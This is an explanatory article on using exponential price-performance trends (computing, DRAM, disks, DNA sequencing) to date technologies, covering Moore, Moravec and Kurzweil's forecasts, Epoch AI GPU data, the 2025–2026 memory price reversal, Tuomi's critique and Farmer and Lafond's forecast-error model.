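# Can exponential trends in information per dollar predict when particular technologies will arrive?

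## What is information per dollar, and how is a date drawn from it?

Information per dollar is the amount of computing, data storage, data transmission or DNA sequencing that one dollar buys. Engineers and economists also call it price-performance. It has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and since the 1960s forecasters have extended curves like this to predict when particular technologies will arrive. Some predictions are for modest milestones, such as a chip with 65,000 components. Others are for human-level artificial intelligence (AI) and the Singularity, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil's name for a profound transformation of human capability by machine intelligence.

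In computing, the usual measure of information per dollar is calculations per second per dollar of hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) applies this measure to graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for training AI systems. It divides a chip's theoretical peak speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), by its purchase price, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings. Older work measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that 1 MIPS cost AI researchers $100,000 in the early 1980s, about $10,000 by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in 1990. Information per dollar rose a hundredfold over that period, although the speed of the machine stayed at 1 MIPS.

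Storage series often give dollars per unit of storage, the inverse of information per dollar. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) lists dollars per terabyte from 1956 to 2023, mostly for the cheapest drives its compiler could find. When that price halves, a dollar buys twice as much storage.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks the cost of DNA sequencing at the centers it funds. Sequencing a human genome cost over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, which draws on the institute's figures. The institute assumes a genome of 3 billion bases, so a dollar bought about 30 bases of a genome in 2001 and 5.7 million in 2022. These costs include labor, reagents, instruments and initial data processing, but not assembling or interpreting the sequence, so they are not the price of a medical test.

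### Exponential growth, doubling times and constant dollars

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Kurzweil (2001) illustrated this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* with the story of the inventor of chess, who asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The inventor had about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth, halfway across the board and 18 million trillion by the last square.

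On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat and then shoots up, which makes it hard to read at either end. A logarithmic chart spaces the vertical axis by multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this chart, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, the growth rate is rising. Moravec and Kurzweil both found such a bend in twentieth-century computing.

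Statisticians do the same thing with a regression. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits the model Y = αe^(βt), where Y is the quantity of interest and t is the year, to chips released from 2007 to 2025. Taking logarithms turns the model into a straight line with slope β, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. By the paper's estimates, performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for calculations on 16-bit numbers and by 31.3% for the more precise 32-bit numbers, which correspond to doubling times of about 2.0 and 2.5 years. Chip speed alone doubled every 1.43 and 1.67 years respectively, but launch prices also rose by 14.8% a year. A forecaster who uses the growth in chip speed instead of the growth in speed per dollar will therefore predict dates that are too early.

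The value of the dollar changes too, so some series use constant dollars, which are adjusted for inflation so that different years can be compared. A billion floating-point operations per second cost $18.7 million in 1984, or $46.4 million in 2018 dollars, according to HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation*. A threshold of "$1,000" in a text from 1984 would therefore be nearly $2,500 in 2018 dollars. Our World in Data converts its GPU prices to 2024 dollars with the US consumer price index, but its *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) uses current dollars, as do Del Sozzo and colleagues. Inflation hardly matters for sequencing, whose price fell by a factor of about 180,000 in two decades, but it matters more for slow trends over long periods.

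### The people who drew the dates

Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points covering 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975 (Computer History Museum, *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*). He measured the number of components on a chip at the size where each component cost least. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore reported that this number was doubling about every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

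Moravec applied the method to machine intelligence, first in *Mind Children* (1988) and again a decade later. He expected computers powerful enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Kurzweil has worked with such curves longer and more publicly than anyone, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The last two both predict human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, information technologies improve exponentially, and the rate of improvement also rises.

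### Trend, threshold and linking assumption

A dated forecast of this type has three parts, which Moravec's 1998 essay illustrates. The trend is the growth of MIPS per $1,000 of computer. The threshold is the level at which something is supposed to happen. Moravec set it at 100 million MIPS for $1,000, based on his estimate of the processing power that would match a human brain. The linking assumption is that the technology appears when the trend reaches the threshold. Moravec stated it in *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his book *Robot*: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

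Trend and threshold together give a date by simple arithmetic. After n doublings the present level has multiplied by 2^n, so the number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the gap. Hence:

crossing date = today + doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level)

Suppose a technology needs a hundred times more computing per dollar than the market offers today. That is 6.64 doublings. If information per dollar doubles every two years, the market will reach the required level in 13.3 years. If it doubles every 2.5 years, that will take 16.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data give roughly these two doubling times for the same family of chips in two number formats, so the choice of format moves the date by more than three years.

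| Gap between threshold and present level | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 19.9 | 24.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 39.9 | 49.8 |

Getting the threshold wrong by a given factor shifts the forecast by the same number of years, however far off the crossing is. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster supposed, the forecast is 3.3 doublings too early, which is 6.6 years at a two-year doubling time. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a factor of 100 amounted to approximately six years at the pace of the time, and that even order-of-magnitude errors would shift his dates only a little. This held for his own estimate of the brain's capacity, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2001 and at 10^16 in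 *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In both texts, $1,000 buys that capacity around 2023.

The same appendix, however, estimates that a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times the earlier figure. That delays the crossing by 10 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and by 20 if it doubles every two years. If the computing a technology needs is uncertain by a factor of a million, the crossing could fall anywhere within a 40-year span at the slower rate.

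An error in the doubling time, by contrast, shifts the date more the further away the threshold is. Moravec reported that computers doubled in capacity every 24 months after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and, apparently, every 12 months in the late 1990s. His threshold is 26.6 doublings above the 1990 level of 1 MIPS for $1,000. Computers would reach it in 2017 if each doubling took 12 months, in 2030 at 18 months and in 2043 at 24 months. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil denies this, and his model shortens the doubling time every year, which brings distant dates closer.

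The threshold includes a sum of money as well as an amount of computing. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. The forecasting project AI Impacts questions this choice in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*. A $1,000 "brain" that did useful work for 40 hours a week over a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, and it could earn several hundred times that. If the threshold allowed $100,000 for the same amount of computing, the required computing per dollar would fall a hundredfold, and at a two-year doubling time the date would move 13.3 years earlier.

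Price data can't establish the linking assumption, because it is a claim about how inventions happen. Moravec offered evidence for it, arguing that AI made little headway between 1960 and 1990 because the computing power available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS, and that reading, speech recognition and robot driving improved once that power began to rise. On this view, programs follow hardware with little delay. Kurzweil's stated position claims less. He calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and argues separately that brain research will supply the software in time. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lays out the steps of that argument and objects that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years, and so never ties it to the hardware date.

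If a level of computing is sufficient for a technology, the technology should arrive no later than the crossing date. If that level is only necessary, the technology should arrive no earlier, and it may come long afterward or never. A government or a large company could still get there before the crossing date, because it can buy today the computing that $1,000 will buy in twenty years. Moravec thought that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of human brainpower, but he set them aside because he doubted that anyone would dedicate a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitating one person. His date therefore also depends on a guess about budgets.

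### Forecasts of prices, products and inventions

Technology forecasts based on such curves differ a good deal in how much they require besides the trend, though people often speak of them as a single activity.

Forecasting a price requires little more than the trend. In 1965, Moore predicted that by 1970 the manufacturing cost per component would fall to a tenth of its 1965 level, which means components per dollar would double every 18 months. Anyone with the cost figures can check his forecast, and it does not depend on what people build with the components.

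When a forecast concerns a product that a lower price would make affordable, engineers already know how to build it, or nearly so, and the threshold can come from a design and a parts list. The forecaster still has to check whether the curve covers the expensive part. Moore's article mentions home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, all without dates, and says that the electronic wristwatch "needs only a display to be feasible today." The price of circuits was no longer the obstacle, and a forecaster could not use a curve for components per chip to predict when the display would arrive. Sequencing has a similar gap, because a hospital offering genome tests must also pay for interpretation, which NHGRI's figures leave out.

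Forecasting an invention that nobody yet knows how to make is much bolder. There is no parts list, so the forecaster has to estimate the threshold by analogy, as Moravec did when he scaled up from the retina to the brain. The linking assumption also has to cover discoveries as well as purchases. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is a forecast of this kind. In remarks reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he says that in 1999 he used the data on calculations per second per constant dollar to predict it for 2029. He has also treated the hardware and the invention as separate matters. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he remarked that many observers accepted his date for hardware equal to the brain, then about twenty years off, but that whether the software would exist was more controversial.

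## Have the trends held?

Computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially, though the rate depends considerably on how one measures it. Memory and disk capacity per dollar have not kept their old pace, and in 2026 the price of memory rose back to roughly its level of fifteen years earlier. This mixed record does not support Kurzweil's claim in *The Singularity Is Near* that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace."

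Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber compared that claim with five data series in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Computations per dollar matched the claim best. They took an existing dataset of MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per constant dollar, added newer processors from hardware review sites, and found that the exponential growth had continued. Kurzweil had published a chart showing the same trend, but they did not rely on it because they could not find his sources or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation. They also warned of a slowdown from "dark silicon", the part of a chip that must stay off to keep the rest from overheating.

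Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, grew exponentially until 2004 and then stalled. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them for more processor cores instead of faster ones. A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book used a 2002 industry roadmap to project clock speed to 2016, but actual speeds fell well short of the projection. The trend in computations per dollar continued because several slow cores can do as many calculations as one fast core. Programs that must run their steps in sequence gained much less, so computations per dollar was the wrong measure for forecasts that depended on them.

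Memory slowed more gradually. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that the capacity per dollar of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, a computer's main working memory) grew almost perfectly exponentially until a recent slowdown. According to a textbook they quote, by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, the capacity of a single chip doubled every 18 months for twenty years, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of SRAM, a faster and more expensive kind of memory, fell steeply during the 1980s and more slowly afterward.

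The price of hard disk storage had been falling exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while, then stayed fairly flat, and by 2014 they had still not returned to the earlier trend. Computing companies that had set their own prices on the assumption that disks would keep getting cheaper struggled to honor them. A natural disaster is in principle a more temporary obstacle than the physical limits that stopped clock speeds from rising, but a company with a three-year plan could not wait for disk prices to return to the trend.

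### How fast does computing per dollar grow?

In 2022 the research organization Epoch AI analyzed 470 GPU models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. It found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. In 2019, Asya Bergal of AI Impacts had estimated a doubling time of 4.4 years for GPUs. A newer Epoch AI analysis, based on what buyers spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, gives 1.7 years. At these rates, a thousandfold gain would take about 25, 44 or 17 years.

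| Series | Doubling time (years) | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal: GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 4.4 | 44 |
| Bergal: GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 3.0 | 30 |
| Epoch AI: GPU with the best price-performance each month | 2.95 | 29 |
| Epoch AI: all 470 GPUs | 2.46 | 25 |
| Epoch AI: GPUs common in machine learning research | 2.07 | 21 |
| Bergal: GPUs, 16-bit fused multiply-add | 1.8 | 18 |
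| Epoch AI: AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber: processors, MIPS per dollar | 1.6 | 16 |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of chips. When the 2022 study included only the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, progress looked slower than for all GPUs. When it included only the 26 models that machine learning researchers commonly used, progress looked faster, though with so few models the interval for the doubling time is wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI suspected that some of this extra speed came from laboratories buying better GPUs as their budgets grew, rather than from improvements in hardware. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* also focuses on the better deals. It follows the 95th percentile of its price-performance data and finds a doubling time of 3.7 years, with no sign of slowing by early 2017.

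Numerical precision matters at least as much. Bergal's three estimates cover the same kind of hardware over the same period, yet the longest doubling time is more than twice the shortest. A chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, and a fused multiply-add does a multiplication and an addition in one step. When a manufacturer builds special circuits for one of these operations, its speed jumps while the others improve at their usual pace. Epoch AI's researchers were skeptical of the 1.8-year figure, which Bergal had drawn from nine data points. In their own data, 16-bit and 32-bit price-performance grew at about the same rate.

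Carelessly changing the number format partway through a price-performance series can create the appearance of growth. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Nvidia's H100 chip at 6.5 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000 for 16-bit numbers and 1.29 × 10^14 for 8-bit numbers. A series that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would therefore roughly double even if the chip and its price stayed the same. The gain is real for AI models that run just as well on 8-bit numbers, but it doesn't help a weather simulation that needs longer ones.

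The spending-weighted series avoids this problem by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. For every quarter, Epoch AI then adds up the performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, and divides it by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell poorly have little effect on the result. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year overall, but by only 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The H100 line improved by only about 25% over the three years, so most of the gain came from buyers switching from one generation to the next.

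Twelve quarters with a single large changeover are thin evidence for a long-run rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so a thousandfold gain would take 14 to 23 years. Comparing only the first quarter of 2023 with the last of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, or a doubling every 2.1 years, which is slower than the fitted line. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar in nine years, or a doubling every 1.7 years, although it compares only two flagship chips.

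The prices are also rough. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay to have them made, while the prices of Nvidia's chips include its large profit margin. If spending shifts toward in-house chips, measured performance per dollar will rise even if no chip improves. In 2022 Epoch AI called a doubling time below two years implausible for GPUs, but its newer estimate is shorter than that. The two results are compatible because the first describes the GPUs on offer and the second describes what large buyers got for their money. A forecaster has to decide which measure the threshold refers to, and the choice shifts the predicted date of a thousandfold gain by about eight years.

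### The memory reversal of 2025–2026

DRAM had one of the longest and steadiest records of any information technology. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, or tenfold every five years. The figures are in 2020 dollars and come from a dataset compiled by John McCallum, a retired computer scientist. From 2010 onward, however, the price in the same dataset fell by only 15% a year, or tenfold every 14 years. In a second dataset, from a market research firm, the recent decline is 12% a year.

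In late 2025 and 2026, memory prices rose instead of falling. Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist who specializes in software performance, wrote in August 2026 that memory was about as expensive per unit as in 2007 and that he could not recall a similar reversal. Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels* (2026) checked his comparison against a price series from Stanford University. The current type of memory, DDR5, cost between $11.41 and $13.28 per gigabyte, a price last seen in 2008. In 2024 dollars, the range was $10.94 to $12.74, last seen in 2011, so inflation accounts for about three years of the apparent setback.

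The series, Stanford's *Memory Prices*, uses McCallum's data up to mid-2024. After that, its compiler, David Shim, uses the price of the cheapest new consumer memory module on Amazon each month. Shim cautions that these are the lowest listed retail prices, not averages, contract prices or confirmed sales, but they are good enough to show a reversal of this size.

They also allow a simple check on the trend. In 2011 a gigabyte cost $11.85 in 2024 dollars. If the price had kept falling by 36% a year, a gigabyte would have cost about 1.5 cents in 2026. At the slower rate of 15% a year, it would have cost about $1.04. The actual price was about 800 times the first figure and eleven times the second. The shortage explains only the factor of eleven. The remaining factor of about 70 comes from the slowdown after 2010, which attracted far less attention.

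The contract prices that large customers pay manufacturers for memory rose even more abruptly. A 16-gigabit (two-gigabyte) DDR5 chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (November 2026). In eleven months, that increase reversed about two and a half halvings of the price, or roughly ten years of progress at the post-2010 rate. The market research firm Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the surge. Server memory had cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the previous boom, in 2018.

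Demand from AI data centers is the main cause of the rise in prices. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, at just under $200 billion, while the number of bits shipped grew by only about 4%. Factories could not raise output quickly, so customers bid up the price. By autumn, demand for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit next to AI processors, was only part of the explanation, though Tom's Hardware had blamed it for the increase. Revenue from high-bandwidth memory had nearly doubled, but its share of total DRAM revenue had fallen because sales of ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint's analysts attributed that growth to AI agents, which do much of their work on general-purpose servers with standard DDR5. Makers of phones and personal computers compete for the same factory capacity, and their shipments fell by about 20%.

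Most of this looks like a shock. Nothing suggests that memory became several times harder to manufacture within a year, and Samsung's record operating profit of roughly $80 billion for the quarter suggests that prices had moved far above costs. New factories or weaker demand could bring prices down again, but it is unclear when. TechRadar reports that suppliers, who profit from scarcity, expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond. The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts a further price rise of 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and faster increases in early 2027. The chairman of the memory company Transcend expected prices to level off, with little chance of a decline. Prices for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, may be closer to leveling off. One benchmark chip held steady at $30.61 in October after 21 months of increases.

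Even a full recovery from the shortage would only return memory prices to the slow decline that began about fifteen years before it. Hennessy's slides for a 2026 workshop at Stanford describe a growing gap between the pace of Moore's law and actual progress, "particularly for memory technologies." If the price were back at its 2025 level in 2030, the shortage would have delayed the decline by five years, and each halving would still take more than four years.

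Expensive memory also raises the cost of computing, because every AI processor needs memory. The spending-weighted series for AI chips measures only arithmetic speed and ends in December 2025, before most of the price increase. Its 49% annual growth may therefore overstate what buyers got for their money in 2026. A technology that needs both fast arithmetic and a large memory has to wait until both are cheap enough.

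### Kurzweil's forecast for 2023

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, in about 2023, but it bought far less. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on the blog Letters from Prometheus, compared the forecast with the data in the appendix to Kurzweil's 2024 book and found a shortfall of two orders of magnitude. The LessWrong essay's table of hardware available in 2023 shows a similar shortfall. Its entries range from 5.2 × 10^13 to 1.29 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000, which is 80 to 190 times too little.

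The size of the miss depends on what counts as a calculation, and Kurzweil's forecast was not specific enough to settle this. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* objected that its table ignored the matrix arithmetic circuits in Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for $1,600. Those circuits have a theoretical peak of 661 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 1,321 trillion if the software can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Even on that most generous count, $1,000 bought about 8 × 10^14 operations per second, which fell short of the forecast by a factor of twelve, or more than three and a half doublings.

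A hundredfold gap would close in about 2034 at the rate of Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, and in about 2039 at the rate for all GPUs. Kurzweil had allowed about six years for an error of this size.

The LessWrong essay nevertheless defends Kurzweil's curve. It adds a 2023 graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, to his chart of computing per dollar since 1900 and finds it close to the line. But on a chart that covers more than a century of exponential growth, a factor of a hundred takes up little height, so a point can look close to the line and still be many years late. The essay's own curve, fitted by eye, has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, which keeps getting shorter. It implies that computing per dollar will grow roughly a thousandfold by 2030, whereas a plain exponential implies tenfold growth.

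According to the argument behind this curve, recent data might mislead because each computing technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Measurements from the past fifteen years cover only the GPU. At any point in the past century, extending the growth rate of the technology then in use would have produced too low a forecast. On this view, a new type of hardware will take over when GPU progress levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

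The data since the late 1990s do not support Kurzweil's law, which requires the doubling time to shrink. Another commenter, a former chip designer, used a public list of the cheapest computing at various dates and found that the first hundredfold improvement took six years, from 1997 to 2003, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven. The doubling time therefore grew from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years. Growth since the essay appeared has also been slower than its curve, which implies roughly an eightfold gain between early 2023 and the end of 2025. The chips in Epoch AI's series improved 2.5-fold over that period. That series covers average purchases rather than the best bargains, so the comparison is loose, but a thousandfold gain by 2030 would now require a further 400-fold gain in four or five years.

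Kurzweil's 2005 book forecast 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in the mid-2040s. Reaching that from 10^14 in 2023 would take 40 doublings in 22 years, or one every six and a half months. Letters from Prometheus gives 10^15 to 10^16 as much more likely. That range seems too low, since even the 2.46-year doubling time leads to about 5 × 10^16 by 2045, and the 1.7-year one to 8 × 10^17. At any of these levels, Kurzweil's forecast would be too high by a factor of more than a hundred million. According to the same essay, his 2024 book still emphasizes the exponential growth of computing per dollar but gives no figures for its future level.

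### Tuomi's objection

Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that growth in transistor counts had never been exponential. Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. If the number had doubled every 18 months, as the popular version of Moore's law had it, the 2000 figure would have been about 1.4 billion higher. Tuomi found that the doubling time lengthened from roughly 22 months in the first decade to 33 months after that and 54 months for the Pentium chips of the 1990s, before manufacturers began to fill their processors with memory.

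For prices, he used economists' estimates of what a computer of constant quality would have cost each year. The price of desktop computers fell by 18% a year between 1976 and 1989, by 34% a year until 1994 and by 41% a year until 1999. The annual decline in memory chip prices slowed from 41% in the late 1970s to about 19% in the early 1990s. Microprocessor prices fell by 12% in 1988 and by 66% in 1995. None of these prices fell at a constant rate, as they would on an exponential trend.

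Tuomi translated the figures for desktop computers into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months and concluded that the cost of computing had never halved every 18 months. He had mistakenly calculated how long a quantity growing at each rate would take to double. At 41% a year, that is 24 months, but a price falling by 41% a year drops to 59% of its starting level after one year and 35% after two, so it halves in about 16 months. The correct halving times are 42, 20 and 16 months. By these estimates, prices in the late 1990s did fall faster than the popular version of Moore's law required, and the decline had been accelerating for two decades, as Kurzweil maintained. The correction strengthens Tuomi's point about irregularity, because the corrected rates are further apart. He also cited a rival estimate for 1995 to 2000, a decline of only 17% a year, which shows how uncertain all such figures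 are.

Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers. In 1967 he had used a machine at MIT that ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, and he had recently bought a 1,000-MIPS machine for $2,000. He wrote that if Tuomi was right, these computers had never existed, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology grows linearly. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi never claimed growth was linear. Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely for very fast growth.

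Kurzweil's two machines are 22 or 23 doublings apart, or about one doubling every year and a half. That is a fair average for 35 years, but the comparison can't show what happened in between, because any two points lie on some exponential curve. The average may be enough for a forecast several decades ahead, but a forecast five years ahead depends heavily on whether the price is falling by 12% or by 66% a year. The measures also differ. Kurzweil counted raw calculations per dollar, while the economists' indexes cover a whole computer, with its disk and other parts, and estimate how buyers value them.

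Tuomi also charged that Moore's law owed its popularity partly to "selective choice of supporting data." The charge has some merit, since clock speed was a standard measure of progress until it stalled, and attention then moved to other measures. Muehlhauser and Rieber defend the emphasis on computations per dollar because most people care about what a computer can do for the money, not about its internal design. That is a good reason to prefer the measure, and the growth in computations per dollar also appears in datasets that Kurzweil had no part in compiling. But this does not establish the general claim about every information technology. In the 1990s, clock speed, disk storage and computations per dollar were all growing exponentially, and a forecaster had no obvious way to tell which would still be doing so in 2014.

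## How far ahead can the price itself be forecast?

Nobody can know in advance which price trend will break, but we can measure how far trend forecasts have usually missed. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) did this for 53 technologies, from DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. Its error formula, applied to DRAM's price history, gives a forecast of about ten years for a hundredfold fall in price, with roughly a two-in-three chance that it takes between 7 and 16 years.

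### A random walk with drift

Price trends are usually extended with a regression line, and this assumes that every departure from the line is temporary. If a shortage doubles the price this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

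y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the inflation-adjusted cost in year t. The drift μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks n_t have a normal distribution with standard deviation K, which measures the technology's volatility. This model is a random walk with drift. Each shock permanently shifts the cost, so a shortage that doubles the price also doubles the forecast for every later year.

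For DRAM, the data give μ = −0.45 and K = 0.38. The price fell by 36% in a typical year, but in about one year out of three it fell by more than 56%, fell by less than 7%, or rose.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the yearly changes over the past m years and add that average to the latest value once for each year of the horizon, τ. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the estimated drift differs from the true one. If the shocks are independent of one another, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the price is:

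K²(τ + τ²/m)

Each future year adds K² to the variance, so the typical error from shocks grows with the square root of the horizon. An error in the drift repeats every year, so it grows in proportion to the horizon, which gives the term τ²/m. Shocks therefore cause more error than the uncertain drift for the first 36 years of a forecast based on 36 years of data, but only for the first five years of one based on five.

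This formula assumes that K is known exactly. Estimating K from a short record multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles the error for m = 5 but adds only 6% for m = 36. The errors then follow Student's t-distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

Price shocks also tend to come in runs. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of one year's shock carry over into the next:

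y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

The variance then becomes:

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

For long records and distant horizons, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the simple variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) as a shortcut. With θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond settled on, the variance nearly doubles and the typical error grows by 38%.

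### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts, forecasts that use only the data available at some past date. They began with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. Most are chemicals, and only five come from computing, electronics and genomics: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

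For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated volatility to pool the errors for milk with those for transistors. They then compared the average squared error at each horizon with the model's prediction.

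Many of these forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 shares nine years of shocks with one made in 1981 for 1991. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated artificial datasets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, ran the same forecasts on them and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the version with independent shocks predicted only about half the observed squared error. With correlated shocks (θ = 0.63), the prediction fell within the simulated range at all horizons from one to 20 years, and the spread of the errors matched Student's distribution about as well as it did in the simulations.

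They agree partly because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors. The evidence for the model is that this one value works at twenty different horizons. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost series, they got an average of about 0.25, and Lafond and colleagues later used 0.23 for the same model. Either value makes the typical error about 20% larger than it would be with independent shocks, while 0.63 makes it 38% larger. The higher value is safer for a forecaster because it reproduces the misses that occurred, whatever caused them.

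When Farmer and Lafond used 16 years of past changes instead of four, forecast errors fell roughly as the formula predicts. If the drift had kept changing, the longer records would have helped less because the older data would have been misleading. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, but few technologies had enough data to test this.

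Forecasters who ignored the trend did much worse with solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from the energy and economic models that inform climate policy. The projected fall in the investment cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year.

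### From a price error to a date error

An error in the price shifts the crossing date, as an error in the threshold does, and the shift is smaller when the trend is steeper. The error in years is approximately the error in the logarithm of the price divided by the size of the drift.

The table below does this with Farmer and Lafond's estimates for five technologies, using all the data they had and θ = 0.63. The errors are one standard deviation, so about a third of outcomes should fall outside them. A price error of "6 times" means six times too high or too low.

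| Technology | Drift μ | Volatility K | Price error, 10 years ahead | Date error, 10 years ahead | Price error, 20 years ahead | Date error, 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 3.2 times | 2.3 years | 6.1 times | 3.6 years |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 5.3 times | 2.9 years | 16 times | 4.8 years |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 6.2 times | 4.1 years | 18 times | 6.4 years |
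| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 114 times | 5.6 years | 3,500 times | 9.7 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.1 times | 7.3 years | 3.2 times | 11.6 years |

A forecast of the price of DNA sequencing in 20 years is almost useless, because it could easily be wrong by a factor of thousands. The price of solar modules is far easier to forecast, but it is harder to predict when they will reach a given price than when sequencing will. The sequencing figures somewhat understate the uncertainty, because they come from only 13 years of data and leave out the correction for estimating K.

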